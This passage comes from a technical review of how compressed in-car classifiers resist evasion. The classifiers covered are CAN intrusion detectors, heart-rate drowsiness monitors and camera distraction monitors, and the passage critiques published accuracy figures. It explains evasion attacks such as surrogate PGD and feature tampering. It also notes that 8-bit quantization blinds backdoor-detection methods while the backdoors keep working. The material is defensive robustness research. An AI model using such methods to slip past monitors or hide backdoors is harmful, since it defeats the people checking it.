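The accelerator shortens only the middle step, so even a much faster chip would still leave 18 milliseconds of other work.

Ahsani and Khalaj improved reliability mainly with a rule that takes almost no computing. The system raises an alert only if the network assigns the same behaviour a probability of at least 75% in every frame for about a second. This rule cut false alerts from 1.2 to 0.3 a minute, which is still 18 an hour. It also delays every alert by about a second, and a single frame below 75% restarts the count, so a monitor that occasionally misclassifies a frame may warn late or not at all. The F1 score, averaged over the 17 behaviours, was 0.82 on drivers and cars not in the training data. Ahsani and Khalaj don't compare accuracy before and after converting the network to 8-bit arithmetic, and they don't test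 evasion.

### Quantization and pruning

Quantization stores a network's numbers in fewer bits. Networks usually train with 32-bit numbers, which can take billions of values, while an 8-bit number can take only 256. To convert a weight between −1 and 1, the software can multiply it by 127 and round to the nearest whole number. A weight of 0.4137 becomes 53, which stands for 0.4173. With 4 bits, the software multiplies by 7 instead, and the same weight becomes 3, which stands for 0.4286.

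Quantizing the driver monitor's parameters from 32 bits to 8 cuts the memory they need from about 63 MB to 16 MB, and whole-number arithmetic is faster and uses less energy. Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) point out in *Breaking TinyML* that most accelerators for small devices, including Coral's, run only quantized networks.

Accuracy often falls only slightly at 8 bits. In the image tests that Huckelberry and colleagues cite, it fell from 88.3% to 87.5% on CIFAR-10, and from 91.3% to 91.0% on detecting whether a picture contains a person. Lower precision risks a larger loss, especially in small models. *Variance-Aware Noisy Training* (2025) and *On Hardening DNNs against Noisy Computations* (2025) both cite earlier work in which large networks recovered from severe quantization after retraining, while smaller ones lost more accuracy. Developers can reduce the loss by simulating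 the rounding during training, as Khandelwal and Shreejith did for their 4-bit network.

An anomaly detector also needs a new alarm threshold after quantization, because rounding changes its scores. In *Deep Defence on Wheels*, the lowest threshold that gave no false alarms on harmless calibration traffic rose from 68 to 73 for one car and from 49 to 52 for another. The calibration used only 150 blocks of traffic per car, so the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2%.

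Pruning, the other common way to shrink a network, can do damage that accuracy understates. In *Input-Layer Starvation*, Biswas (2026) removed 80% of the weights from every layer of a detector that sorts traffic on networks of connected devices into 34 types. Accuracy fell by 16 points, but the F1 score averaged over the types halved, from 0.54 to 0.27, and the rate of false alerts doubled. Most of the damage came from pruning the first layer from 192 weights to 38, which left nearly half of its filters with no input. Keeping all 192 reduced the loss in F1 score to 0.013 and made almost no difference to the network's size.

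The pruned detector often misidentified the type of attack, but it didn't pass more attacks as harmless than the unpruned one did. Biswas tested it on ordinary traffic, so this result doesn't show whether pruning helps an attacker who alters messages to avoid detection.

### Costs in training and costs in the car

Some defences add work only during development, while others add it to every decision the car makes:

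| Defence | Extra work in development | Extra work for each decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial training of the same model | Altering examples and learning from them | None |
| Lower alarm threshold | Recalibration | None, but more alarms to handle |
| Althunayyan's second stage | Training an autoencoder | 0.031 ms on a desktop-class processor |
| Maverick's monitor | Up to 199 minutes of training | 0.056 to 0.074 ms on a PC |
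| More trees in an ensemble | Growing the trees | Rises with each tree |

Althunayyan also tried adversarial training. BIM changes to the payload bytes lowered the detector's accuracy on the Car Hacking dataset from 99.99% to 96.04%, and retraining on altered messages raised it to 99.98%. Judging by the published counts, half of the test messages were probably unaltered, in which case the attack fooled the detector on about 8% of the altered ones, not 4%. The thesis doesn't describe a new attack computed against the retrained detector, so the 99.98% figure may overstate the recovery.

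Adversarial training doesn't increase the computation a car has to do if its existing network is large enough to learn from the training. The smallest networks that Mądry and colleagues tested were not large enough. If the car's network is also too small, the car has to run a larger one for every message.

The computing needs of tree ensembles are easier to estimate. Suppose a control unit's processor runs at 200 MHz, each comparison in a tree takes ten clock cycles, and the detector may use a tenth of the processor's time. That allows 2 million comparisons a second, or about 440 for each message on a bus carrying 4,500 a second. The unit could then run about 44 trees, each ten levels deep. At eight bytes for each comparison or leaf, they would need up to 0.7 MB of memory. These assumptions are illustrative, and a powerful gateway could run many more trees. But on such a unit, neither Barletta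 and colleagues' forest of 81 trees nor the 254-tree ensembles in the Maverick tests would run within the detector's share of processor time.

A car's computer may also have to train the model. Althunayyan proposes federated learning, in which each car trains on its own traffic and sends only the updated parameters to a server, so the raw data stay private. Adversarial training would multiply this work, because each car would also have to compute the altered messages.

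### Whether compression makes evasion easier

Research on image classifiers disagrees about how quantization affects evasion, and much of the disagreement comes from the choice of attack. Huckelberry and colleagues compare their own results with earlier ones by Costa and Pinto. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | 32-bit network | 8-bit network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (Costa and Pinto) | 88.3% | 87.5% |
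| ZOO | 24.7% | 87.5% |
| Square Attack, small changes per pixel | 6.1% | 82.3% |
| Boundary | 7.7% | 6.5% |
| None (Huckelberry and colleagues) | 84.8% | 85.3% |
| PGD through a surrogate | 40.2% | 38.0% |

Quantizing the network to 8 bits worked very well against ZOO and the Square Attack, but it did not make the network much harder to fool with the Boundary attack or the surrogate attack. ZOO and the Square Attack both search by changing the input and watching the network's confidence scores. ZOO's changes are so small that the score often stays the same after rounding, which gives the search no direction to follow. The Boundary attack uses only the network's final verdict, and the surrogate attack searches on a network without rounding.

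The attack did about equal damage to both versions, so the results don't support Huckelberry and colleagues' claim that it exploits a weakness specific to quantized hardware. The results do show that a failed direct search is poor evidence of resistance, as it was for CANdito. The attacker needed 50,000 queries to train the surrogate, and these would take between half an hour and 3.4 hours on the three microcontroller boards they timed. The same PGD attack was much weaker on person detection, which like intrusion detection has only two possible answers, lowering the 8-bit network's accuracy from 86.1% to 75.7%.

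Rounding can either erase an attacker's change or enlarge it. Suppose a network rounds values to the nearest 0.1. Raising 0.340 by 0.002 has no effect, because both values round to 0.3. Raising 0.349 by 0.002 gives 0.351, which rounds to 0.4 instead of 0.3, so the change becomes fifty times larger. *On Hardening DNNs against Noisy Computations* cites earlier findings that simple quantization can amplify an attack in this way, and that resistance to attack does not rise or fall steadily with the number of bits.

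*Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) found that low-bit networks weakened attacks that change many pixels slightly, but gave little protection against patches, which change one area of the image heavily. Patches made for a network at one precision also worked well at others. A forger who rewrites a whole payload byte makes a similarly large change, so running a CAN detector at low precision is unlikely to protect it from that attacker.

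Compression can also defeat methods for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model during training. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) found that every method it tested failed once the models were converted to 8 bits, while the backdoors still worked more than 99% of the time. Backdoors are a form of poisoning, not evasion, but a monitor that reads a network's internal values could have the same problem if its developers checked it only at full precision.

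There appears to be no published test of how compression affects evasion of a CAN detector or a driver monitor. Khandelwal and Shreejith, like Ahsani and Khalaj, tested compressed models but did not try to evade them. Hossain and Moriano attacked CAN detectors but did not compare compressed and uncompressed models. Until someone makes that comparison, a carmaker can't assume that a detector hardened on a desktop computer will resist evasion equally well after compression. To check, it would have to attack the compressed model with its final alarm threshold and include attacks through a surrogate, because rounding alone can make a direct search fail.

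## Drowsiness classifiers that read heart rate

A monitor that reads the driver's heartbeat can use a far smaller model than one that reads camera images, because it can reduce two minutes of recording to a few dozen numbers that an ordinary tree ensemble can classify. The most detailed robustness test of such a monitor appears to be Vitorino and colleagues' *Adversarial Robustness and Feature Impact Analysis for Driver Drowsiness Detection* (2023). Later studies have recorded more drivers or used stricter recording conditions, but they don't test evasion.

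### From heartbeats to features

Heart rate variability is the variation in the time between heartbeats. In a healthy heart, these intervals keep changing as the body adjusts to physical and mental demands (Shaffer and Ginsberg, 2017, *An Overview of Heart Rate Variability Metrics and Norms*). An electrocardiogram (ECG) shows each beat as a sharp peak, and software measures the gaps between peaks.

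Two common measures of variability are SDNN, the standard deviation of the intervals, and RMSSD, which uses the differences between neighbouring intervals. *The effectiveness of time domain and nonlinear heart rate variability metrics* defines them for $N$ intervals $RR_1, \dots, RR_N$ as

$$\text{SDNN} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left(RR_k - \overline{RR}\right)^2} \qquad \text{RMSSD} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\left(RR_k - RR_{k+1}\right)^2}$$

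Five invented intervals of 800, 850, 790, 840 and 820 milliseconds would give these values:

| Feature | Meaning | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean heart rate | Beats per minute | 73 |
| SDNN | Spread of the intervals | 25 ms |
| RMSSD | Typical change from one interval to the next | 47 ms |
| pNN50 | Share of changes above 50 ms | 25% |
| pNN20 | Share of changes above 20 ms | 75% |

Other features measure the slow and fast waves in the variation separately, or how irregular the sequence is. The software computes all the features for each window of the recording and writes them in a row, and the classifier receives only these rows.

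Window length matters because the slowest waves take 25 seconds each. A 30-second window contains only about one of them, while a window of 120 to 150 seconds contains about five or six. But a longer window also mixes older heartbeats with recent ones and delays the warning. Vitorino and colleagues compared several lengths and found that 120 to 150 seconds worked best, a period in which a car at 100 km/h travels 3.3 to 4.2 kilometres. *Driver Fatigue Detection Using Heart Rate Variability Features from 2-Minute Electrocardiogram Signals* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also used two minutes.

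### Whether the heart gives an earlier warning

Drowsiness may change a driver's heartbeat before it affects their driving, so a classifier that reads heartbeats could give an earlier warning. One branch of the nervous system speeds the heart up for action and another slows it down at rest, and drowsiness shifts the balance towards the second. Vaussenat, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *Early Drowsiness Detection via Second-Order Derivative Analysis of Heart Rate Variability*, tested this with 25 young adults in a driving simulator, using electrodes built into the seat. On average, the heart-based alarm came 5.8 minutes before an alarm based on eye closure and 6.8 minutes before a crash.

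I don't think these lead times show much. The participants crashed 1,591 times in about 75 hours, or once every 2.8 minutes on average, and the study looked for the first alarm in the 15 minutes before each crash. Those 15 minutes could easily include several earlier crashes, so an alarm counted as coming before one crash may have followed another. The study also doesn't report how often the alarm went off without a crash, which matters because a constant alarm would have the longest lead time.

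The alarm relied on how quickly the intervals between heartbeats were changing. Such features scored 0.573 at predicting a crash within a minute, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. All the heart features together scored 0.863, while driving measures such as steering and lane position scored 0.999. Heart signals may still be useful when a lane-keeping system is steering, because the driver's own steering then provides little information.

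It is also unclear how drowsiness affects the heartbeat. In *Towards Generalizable Drowsiness Monitoring with Physiological Sensors*, Wang, Ayas and colleagues (2025) compared four datasets and found that different causes of drowsiness, such as fatigue and boredom, can produce different bodily responses. A classifier trained on one kind of drowsiness may therefore misjudge another, even when no one is trying to mislead it. A more stable heart rate was one of the few signs that were consistent across the datasets. This is hard to reconcile with Vaussenat and colleagues, who expect drowsiness to raise RMSSD, a measure of beat-to-beat variation.

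### The 2023 experiment

Vitorino and colleagues used DROZY, a public set of recordings from 14 people who took reaction-time tests as they became more sleep-deprived. They divided the recordings into windows that each overlapped the next by half, computed 31 features per window, and trained several kinds of model to label each window awake or drowsy. XGBoost, a boosted-tree method, was the most reliable.

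They then used Shapley values to find out which features mattered. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution to a prediction over all the orders in which the features could be added. Averaging the sizes of these contributions over many windows ranks the features.

New models trained on only the 18 highest-ranked features performed as well as the originals. This is plausible because many heart features carry nearly the same information. RMSSD, for instance, is almost the same as the standard deviation of the changes between successive heartbeat intervals, so a classifier that has one gains little from the other.

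In their sleep-deprivation study, Elber Duverger and colleagues found that removing features could even help. They trained a random forest on different subsets of 27 features and tested it on people it had not seen:

| Features | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Time-domain only (such as SDNN and RMSSD) | 90.3% |
| Nine chosen by an automatic ranking | 86.3% |
| All 27 | 85.2% |
| Irregularity measures only | 83.7% |
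| Slow and fast waves only | 75.1% |

The lead of the time-domain group may be partly luck, since the researchers picked it after seeing these results and had only twelve participants.

Using fewer features doesn't by itself make a tree ensemble much smaller, because its size depends mainly on the number and depth of its trees. It does reduce the computation needed to produce the features, especially if a whole group can be dropped. Without the wave measures, for example, the monitor no longer has to calculate a frequency spectrum for each window.

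### Evasion and adversarial training

To test evasion, Vitorino and colleagues altered the data rows for drowsy people so that the models would label them awake, which in a car would suppress the warning. They followed the method that Vitorino, Praça and Maia had used to test intrusion detectors for networks of connected devices. It constrains the changes to keep the altered rows realistic.

All the models were susceptible to attack. Adversarial training significantly raised their scores under attack, and XGBoost benefited most. The paper shows most of these scores only in a bar chart, which is better for ranking the models than for estimating precisely how much the attack lowered each one's score.

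XGBoost probably did well on ordinary data because trees can handle features measured in both milliseconds and percentages, and can combine them without a large training set. Its gain from adversarial training may come from each new tree correcting earlier errors, so that training focuses on the altered rows the ensemble still misclassifies, much as in Kantchelian and colleagues' adversarial boosting. Nobody has tested this explanation on heart data.

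The ranking may not hold on other data. In the study of connected devices, evasion affected a random forest less than the other models on a two-class task, and drowsiness detection is also a two-class task here. That study also used the same method to alter examples for training and for the attack. If the drowsiness study did too, XGBoost's advantage may not extend to other kinds of alteration, such as the larger ones that evaded Viti's hardened CAN detectors.

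#### Fewer features and resistance to evasion

The evasion test covered only the models with 18 features, so it can't show whether dropping the other 13 made evasion easier or harder. Results on other kinds of data are mixed. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020) cites evidence that attackers can evade a classifier with fewer changes after its designers remove features. *Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection* (2018) describes the research as contradictory, and finds that linear classifiers are harder to evade if they select their features during training.

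Vitorino, Silva and colleagues later combined feature selection with adversarial training on computer-network traffic (*Reliable Feature Selection for Adversarially Robust Cyber-Attack Detection*, 2024). The models resisted evasion much better without raising more false alarms. But the researchers also made the training data more varied, so the improvement can't be credited to the smaller feature set.

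How much using fewer features helps an attacker evade a heart-rate classifier depends on where the attacker intervenes. An attacker who edits the computed features has fewer values to change if there are 18 instead of 31. One who has to alter the heartbeats can't set each feature separately, because changing a single interval shifts SDNN, RMSSD and most of the others together. Using fewer features could still help this attacker, since the altered heartbeats have to look normal on fewer measures.

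### New drivers and missing heartbeats

Vitorino and colleagues split their half-overlapping windows into training and test sets at random rather than by person. A test window could therefore share half its heartbeats with a training window from the same person, and the scores may be a poor guide to performance on a new driver.

*Impact of Missing Inter-Beat Intervals on Heart Rate Variability Features*, a later study from CardioID, the company that worked on the 2023 experiment, shows how much this can matter. Styanidis, Lourenço and colleagues recorded 20 people over four simulator drives each, two by day and two at night. The drivers rated their own sleepiness, and the classifiers used eight time-domain features from two-minute windows that also overlapped by half. With a random split that put four-fifths of the windows in the training set, about 96% of test windows would have had at least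 one overlapping neighbour in that set.

The researchers compared this split with a test on people the classifier had never seen. They also removed up to 30% of the heartbeats, either at random or in blocks, to imitate a driver whose hands leave a sensor on the steering wheel. The table gives accuracy:

| Classifier | Random split, all beats | 30% missing at random | 30% missing in blocks | New driver, all beats |
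| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random forest | 78.8% | 74.3% | 75.9% | 56.3% |
| Gradient boosting | 75.8% | 72.8% | 72.8% | 54.9% |
| Support vector machine | 71.2% | 69.6% | 70.7% | 55.6% |

Accuracy fell by less than 5 percentage points when almost a third of the heartbeats were missing, but by 16 to 23 points when the classifiers were tested on a new driver. Accuracy on new drivers was around 55%, not much better than guessing between two possible answers. Boosted trees did no better than the random forest here.

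Missing beats caused a small loss in performance, but Styanidis and colleagues removed the same share of beats from every window, so the classifiers had also trained on incomplete recordings. A classifier trained on complete recordings could do worse when a sensor suddenly drops out.

Elber Duverger and colleagues did far better on unseen people, at 86% to 91%, partly because they left out the drives between the first and the last. They also rescaled each person's features using that person's own data, which included both the rested and the tired drive. A monitor in a car can't do this for a new driver until it has recordings of that driver in both states.

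A monitor with poor accuracy on new drivers may miss many who are drowsy even without an attack. An attacker can then lower recall only a little further, as with the replay attacks on CAN detectors.

### A deliberate attacker or a bad sensor

Vitorino and colleagues present their test as a check on both faulty input and perturbed signals, but the altered rows don't closely match either. The evasion test altered rows to make drowsy drivers look awake, whereas errors from a loose electrode are untargeted and can also make an alert driver look drowsy, a direction the test didn't cover. The results are better read as a bad case for missed warnings than as an estimate of how often a poor sensor would cause them.

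Real sensor faults also tend to remove data instead of shifting it slightly. In the seat-electrode study, movement and synthetic clothing could distort the signal until the software no longer recognised the beats. Vaussenat and colleagues excluded 8.3% of the recording time for poor quality, and expect vibration to make a real car a harder test than their simulator.

A deliberate attacker faces a different obstacle, because no real heartbeat could produce some of the altered rows. Any change between intervals that exceeds 50 milliseconds also exceeds 20, so pNN50 can never be larger than pNN20. In the five-beat example, raising pNN50 to 80% while leaving pNN20 at 75% would produce an impossible row. Limits on single features would not prevent this, because each value is reasonable on its own. Only someone who controlled the software between the sensor and the classifier could submit such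 a row, and they might find it easier to switch off the warning.

Attacks on brain-wave monitors also require access to the monitor's software, although they alter a signal instead of a row of summary features. The survey *EEG-based Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs)* (2020) describes work by Meng and colleagues, who used tiny changes to the signal to shift a driver's estimated drowsiness by at least a fixed amount. *Alignment-Based Adversarial Training (ABAT) for Improving the Robustness and Accuracy* (2024), which applies adversarial training to brain-wave classifiers, explains that the usual attack inserts its changes after the signal processing and just before the classifier.

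For a driver who just wants no warnings, it is easier to take a hand off the wheel. CardioID's CardioWheel reads the ECG through a conductive steering-wheel cover and needs both hands on it. VALU3S's *Driver state recognition reliability under uncooperative environments*, a test plan from a research project on automated systems, includes drivers who don't hold the wheel properly and warns that processing the resulting data leads to wrong conclusions. Styanidis and colleagues had CardioWheel recordings from their drivers but used chest recordings instead, because the wheel lost the signal whenever people let go.

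Taking a hand off the wheel requires no knowledge of the classifier, no queries and no computing. Adversarial training on altered rows doesn't address it, because there may be no usable row to classify. If the monitor does nothing when the signal is missing, the driver has evaded it. Raising an alarm instead would also bother every driver who steers with one hand but isn't drowsy. The choice becomes more serious if the monitor controls more than a warning, as in *Drowsiness-Aware Adaptive Autonomous Braking System based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which feeds heart-based drowsiness detection into automatic braking.

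## Drowsiness and distraction classifiers that use a camera

A camera can monitor a driver who has let go of the steering wheel, which electrodes in the wheel can't do. But its classifier takes in thousands of pixel values instead of a few dozen features, so an attacker has many more numbers to change. The main evasion experiments on these classifiers use single images, whereas warnings in a car are based on many consecutive images.

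### From single frames to a warning

In each video frame, a typical monitor finds the face and eyes and judges whether the eyes are closed or where they are looking. It then combines these judgements over time. *Real-Time Sleepiness Detection for Driver State Monitoring System* (2025) distinguishes monitors that process only the eye region from those that process the whole face. Ahsani and Khalaj skip the search for the eyes and use one network to label the whole frame.

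Because of the last step, one wrong frame often does not change the result. Suppose a camera records 20 frames a second, and the monitor warns if the eyes are closed in at least 30% of the frames over a minute, or 360 out of 1,200. If a drowsy driver's eyes are closed in 480 frames, the monitor has to misread at least 121 of them as open to fail to warn.

Ahsani and Khalaj's rule is less tolerant of errors, because one misread frame restarts its one-second count. At 20 frames a second, an eye closure of one and a half seconds lasts 30 frames, and a single error in the middle splits it into two runs, both shorter than the 20 frames the rule needs.

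Their tests with and without this rule show that accuracy on frames is a poor guide to the quality of the warnings:

| Version of the monitor | F1 score | False alerts per minute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | 0.71 | 1.80 |
| With extra labels for look-alike behaviour | 0.78 | 1.20 |
| With the time rule | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| With both | 0.82 | 0.30 |

The extra labels cover harmless acts that resemble dangerous ones, such as touching one's hair. These labels improved the F1 score more than the time rule did, but the rule removed far more false alerts. Ahsani and Khalaj give no figures for real alerts that the rule delayed or cancelled.

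Errors also tend to cluster, because neighbouring frames look almost the same and whatever makes the classifier misread one will probably make it misread the next. A 5% error rate on photographs could come from scattered errors that the time rule filters out, or from a few drivers whose eyes the monitor always misreads.

### Closed eyes in photographs

In *Towards Evaluating Driver Fatigue with Robust Deep Learning Models*, Alparslan, Alparslan and Burlick (2020) trained two small convolutional networks to tell closed eyes from open ones. One was trained on 24-by-24-pixel greyscale patches showing only an eye, and the other on amateur photographs of whole faces.

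The abstract reports 95.84% accuracy for the eye network and 80.01% for the face network, and says that adversarial training and added data improved the face network by 6%. The paper's own results contradict the last claim:

| Network | Training accuracy, ordinary → with altered copies | Test accuracy, ordinary → with altered copies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eye | 95.8% → 91.5% | 94.8% → 91.3% |
| Face | 96.6% → 80.0% | 92.7% → 79.4% |

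The 80.01% is the face network's accuracy after the supposed improvement, and it is almost 17 points lower than before. Both headline figures also appear to be training accuracies. The paper's captions and column headings label the results differently, but its conclusion reports 94% on test data for the eye network, which matches the captions. The 6% may come from a remark that *removing* the altered copies improved the eye network by that amount.

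"Adversarial training" here means adding randomly rotated, shifted, stretched, zoomed or flipped copies of images to the training data. Because nobody searched for changes that would fool the network, this training may prepare a monitor for a badly mounted camera but not for an attacker.

Alparslan and colleagues also report that the altered copies raised recall by about 5%, and they suggest that this would help to catch drowsy drivers. Their counts for the eye network point the other way:

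| Training of the eye network | Closed eyes missed, of 470 | Open eyes taken for closed, of 492 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 15 | 33 |
| With altered copies | 46 | 21 |

Recall rose for open eyes, so the network raised fewer false alarms, but it missed three times as many closed eyes, the more dangerous error in a drowsiness monitor. The face network can't be checked the same way because the paper prints identical counts for both versions.

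### Attacks on the eye-closure networks

*Robust SleepNets* (Alparslan and Kim, 2021) attacked the same network design with FGSM, PGD and DeepFool, then retrained each network on altered images and attacked it again with new images computed against the retrained version. The table gives accuracy under attack before and after retraining. The "varied" networks were also trained on the rotated and shifted copies.

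| Network | Unaltered images | PGD | FGSM | DeepFool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eye | 95% | 82% → 82% | 52% → 54% | 56% → 55% |
| Eye, varied | 93% | 87% → 85% | 51% → 51% | 69% → 50% |
| Face | 90% | 79% → 81% | 49% → 49% | 62% → 53% |
| Face, varied | 73% | 84% → 83% | 51% → 51% | 60% → 50% |

Under FGSM, three of the networks seem to have given the same answer for every image rather than guessing at random. The face test set in the 2020 paper contains 239 images with closed eyes and 246 with open eyes. The ordinary face network scored 49.28%, which is 239 out of 485, so it probably answered "closed" every time. The varied face network scored 50.72%, which is the share of images with open eyes. The varied eye network's 51.14% also matches the share of open eyes in its test set.

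The three networks' accuracies differ by less than 2 points, but in a car the first would warn the driver constantly and the other two would never detect a closed eye. The attack could also have been stronger, since one that reversed every correct answer would have pushed accuracy towards zero.

The PGD results are harder to believe. PGD usually does more damage than FGSM, but here it did much less, and the varied face network was 11 points more accurate on the attacked images than on the originals. Alparslan and Kim suggest that closed eyes occupy too small a part of the image for PGD to alter successfully, but FGSM worked on the same images. They also say that, as a shortcut, they generated greyscale altered images even from colour photographs, and they warn that others may get different results. I would not read the 79% to 87% accuracy under PGD as resistance to evasion.

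Retraining barely changed accuracy under FGSM and lowered it under DeepFool by up to 19 points. This may be because Alparslan and Kim altered the training images in advance, whereas Mądry and colleagues' method computes new changes throughout training. The network may also be too small. It has about a million parameters, but only 6 filters in its first convolutional layer and 16 in its second. Alparslan and Kim don't report the retrained networks' accuracy on unaltered images, so the defence's effect on that accuracy is also unknown.

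### Bus drivers and Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

In *Driver Distraction Detection in Extreme Conditions Using Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, Hollósi, Kovács and colleagues (2025) asked whether a different type of network would resist evasion better. They used 11,665 colour images of nine bus drivers in real traffic in Hungary, with five labels: calling, texting, talking, drowsy and normal.

In an ordinary network layer, each connection multiplies its input by a weight. In a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, or KAN, each connection instead passes its input through a curve whose shape the network learns:

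$$\text{ordinary: } y_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j \qquad\qquad \text{KAN: } y_i = \sum_j \phi_{ij}(x_j)$$

Kolmogorov-Arnold networks are named after a theorem that any continuous function of several variables can be built by adding and nesting functions of one variable. Alter, Lapid and Sipper (2024), in *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, explain why this design might help against evasion. Spreading the complexity over many gentle curves may make the output change less abruptly when the input changes slightly, which would give the network a lower Lipschitz constant.

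Hollósi and colleagues trained 38 networks, some ordinary and some with KAN layers, and tested them with FGSM. The attack could change each pixel by up to 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range. They measured accuracy after each of 35 passes through the training data and reported both the best and the last result:

| Network | Unaltered, last pass | Attacked, best pass | Attacked, last pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
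| ConvNet (small) | 91% | 45% | 19% |
| ConvNet with KAN layer | 95% | 71% | 46% |
| ResNet18 | 93% | 28% | 23% |
| ResNet18 with KAN layer | 93% | 60% | 58% |
| VGG13 | 93% | 62% | 54% |
| VGG13 with KAN layers | 93% | 59% | 39% |

The paper's best result under attack, 71%, comes from picking the highest-scoring of 35 versions of the network after seeing the scores. By the last pass, the same network scored 46%. A classifier that always output "talking", the most common label, would score 33%, and more than half of the 38 networks finished below that.

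#### Whether small networks gained most

According to the abstract, KANs improved resilience "particularly in low-complexity networks". The published accuracies allow a check. The next table compares each KAN version with its ordinary counterpart under attack and averages the differences within each family of networks:

| Family | Average change, best pass | Average change, last pass | KAN version better on the last pass |
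| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low-complexity | +9 points | +3 points | 2 of 4 |
| ResNet | +8 points | +12 points | 5 of 6 |
| DenseNet | +3 points | +9 points | 5 of 5 |
| VGG | +4 points | −3 points | 1 of 5 |

The claim only just holds for the best pass, where most of the low-complexity gain comes from ConvNet alone, and it fails for the last pass. The results better support a narrower claim about small convolutional networks. By the last pass, the cut-down versions of the three larger families had all gained 9 to 27 points from KAN layers, as had ConvNet, while the small networks without convolution had mostly got worse.

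I would still treat this as a hint. Hollósi and colleagues report one training run per network, and ConvNet with a KAN layer lost 25 points between its best and last passes, so a difference of a few points between two networks means little. The paper also doesn't make clear whether the networks were trained on altered images or only tested on them.

A KAN layer also tends to have more parameters than an ordinary layer of the same size. To match the two types at about 508,000 parameters, Alter and colleagues gave the ordinary network 640 hidden units and the KAN only 64, because each curve in the KAN took ten parameters. Hollósi and colleagues swapped in KAN layers of the same size, so their KAN versions probably had more parameters. Some of the improvement may therefore come from extra capacity, which would support the view that resisting evasion takes a larger model.

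The reported accuracy on unaltered images probably overstates the accuracy for a new driver. Hollósi and colleagues assigned images to training and validation at random, so the same nine drivers appear in both sets. The drowsiness classifiers of Styanidis and colleagues scored at least 16 points lower on people absent from the training set than they did with this kind of split.

The paper also presents FGSM as a stand-in for bad weather and poor visibility. But FGSM makes small changes chosen to mislead the network, while glare or a dirty lens hides part of the scene. The recordings cover only minor changes in weather, such as sun and cloud.

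### Stronger attacks and larger networks

A one-step attack can make a KAN look much safer than it is. *KAN-Robust-Bench* (Meymani and Razavi-Far, 2026) tested three KAN designs on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, using one-step FGSM and 50-step PGD. Both attacks could change each pixel by about as much as in the bus study.

| Network and training | Unaltered | One step | 50 steps |
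| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KANICE, ordinary | 85% | 36% | 6% |
| KANICE, adversarial | 85% | 63% | 38% |
| PoolKANNeXt, ordinary | 86% | 19% | 2% |
| PoolKANNeXt, adversarial | 85% | 64% | 55% |
| KAN-Mixers, ordinary | 76% | 26% | 8% |
| KAN-Mixers, adversarial | 74% | 55% | 41% |

Without adversarial training, none of the three designs withstood the longer attack. With it, they kept 38% to 55% accuracy and lost less than 2 percentage points on unaltered images. The training method mattered far more than the choice of design. A distraction classifier that scores 58% against a one-step attack could therefore do much worse against an attacker who takes fifty steps.

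Alter and colleagues compared KANs with ordinary networks of similar size. Large KANs were often harder to evade, but small and medium ones were not consistently so, which is the opposite of what the bus study's abstract suggests. On handwritten digits, their convolutional KANs scored 5%, 30% and 31% under PGD as size increased, while the ordinary networks scored below 1% at every size. But on CIFAR-10, whose images are in colour like the bus study's camera images, every network of both types scored zero.

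Size alone didn't help the ordinary networks in the bus study either. By the last pass, the 18-layer and 152-layer ResNets both scored 23% under attack. Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs capacity to learn from adversarial training, but not that a large network resists evasion without it, so the two results are compatible. A more useful experiment for a carmaker would train small and large driver monitors against a many-step attack and compare them at the same false-alarm rate, but none of the driver studies here did this.

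### Infrared cameras, video and access to the images

The cameras in many cars also differ from those in the experiments. *Texture-Shape Bias Balancing for Robust Synthetic-to-Real Semantic Segmentation in Automotive NIR Imagery* (2026) describes near-infrared cameras as the de facto choice inside the cabin because they work in both darkness and sunlight. These cameras usually light the driver with short infrared flashes timed to the shutter. The bus study used colour images and the eye-closure studies used ordinary photographs, so their accuracy figures, with or without an attack, may not apply to an infrared monitor.

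A related experiment suggests that an attacker may not need the exact model. *SRED*, a study of classifiers that identify a driver's emotions from the face, computed altered images on one network and tested them on other networks trained in a similar way. The accuracy of MobileNetV2, a compact network, fell from 74.11% to 7.77% on one set of face images.

Classifiers that take in whole video sequences can use movement as well as appearance, but they can still be evaded. Mumcu and Yilmaz's *Multimodal Attack Detection for Action Recognition Models* (2024) presents a detector for attacks on networks that recognise human actions in video. Across 16 combinations of attack and network, its average score was 0.911, compared with 0.645 for the best earlier detector and 0.5 for guessing. *VCR-Bench* (2026) is an open-source benchmark for the robustness of video classifiers in general. No published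 study seems to measure how often evasion suppresses a driver monitor's final warning.

In the eye-closure and bus studies, the researchers altered digital images after the camera had taken them. To do the same in a car, an attacker would need access to the link between camera and classifier and would have to keep altering frames as they arrived, which puts slow methods at a disadvantage. Alparslan and Kim found that DeepFool took about ten times as long as FGSM or PGD. A driver without access to the link can change only what the camera sees. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) reports that physical changes can mislead classifiers in near-infrared, but that doesn't establish how any particular driver monitor would respond.

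## What vehicle approval rules require

A carmaker can sell a new car model in the EU only after type approval, in which a national authority checks the model against common rules. These rules require carmakers to include warnings for drowsy and distracted drivers and to protect their vehicles against cyberattacks. They do not prescribe a test in which someone tries to evade a driver monitor or an intrusion detector.

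Article 6 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019), known as the General Safety Regulation, requires both drowsiness and distraction warnings. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) gives the details for drowsiness warnings, and its Regulation 2023/2590 gives those for distraction warnings. The distraction tests are in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/...* (2023).

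| | Drowsiness warning | Distraction warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
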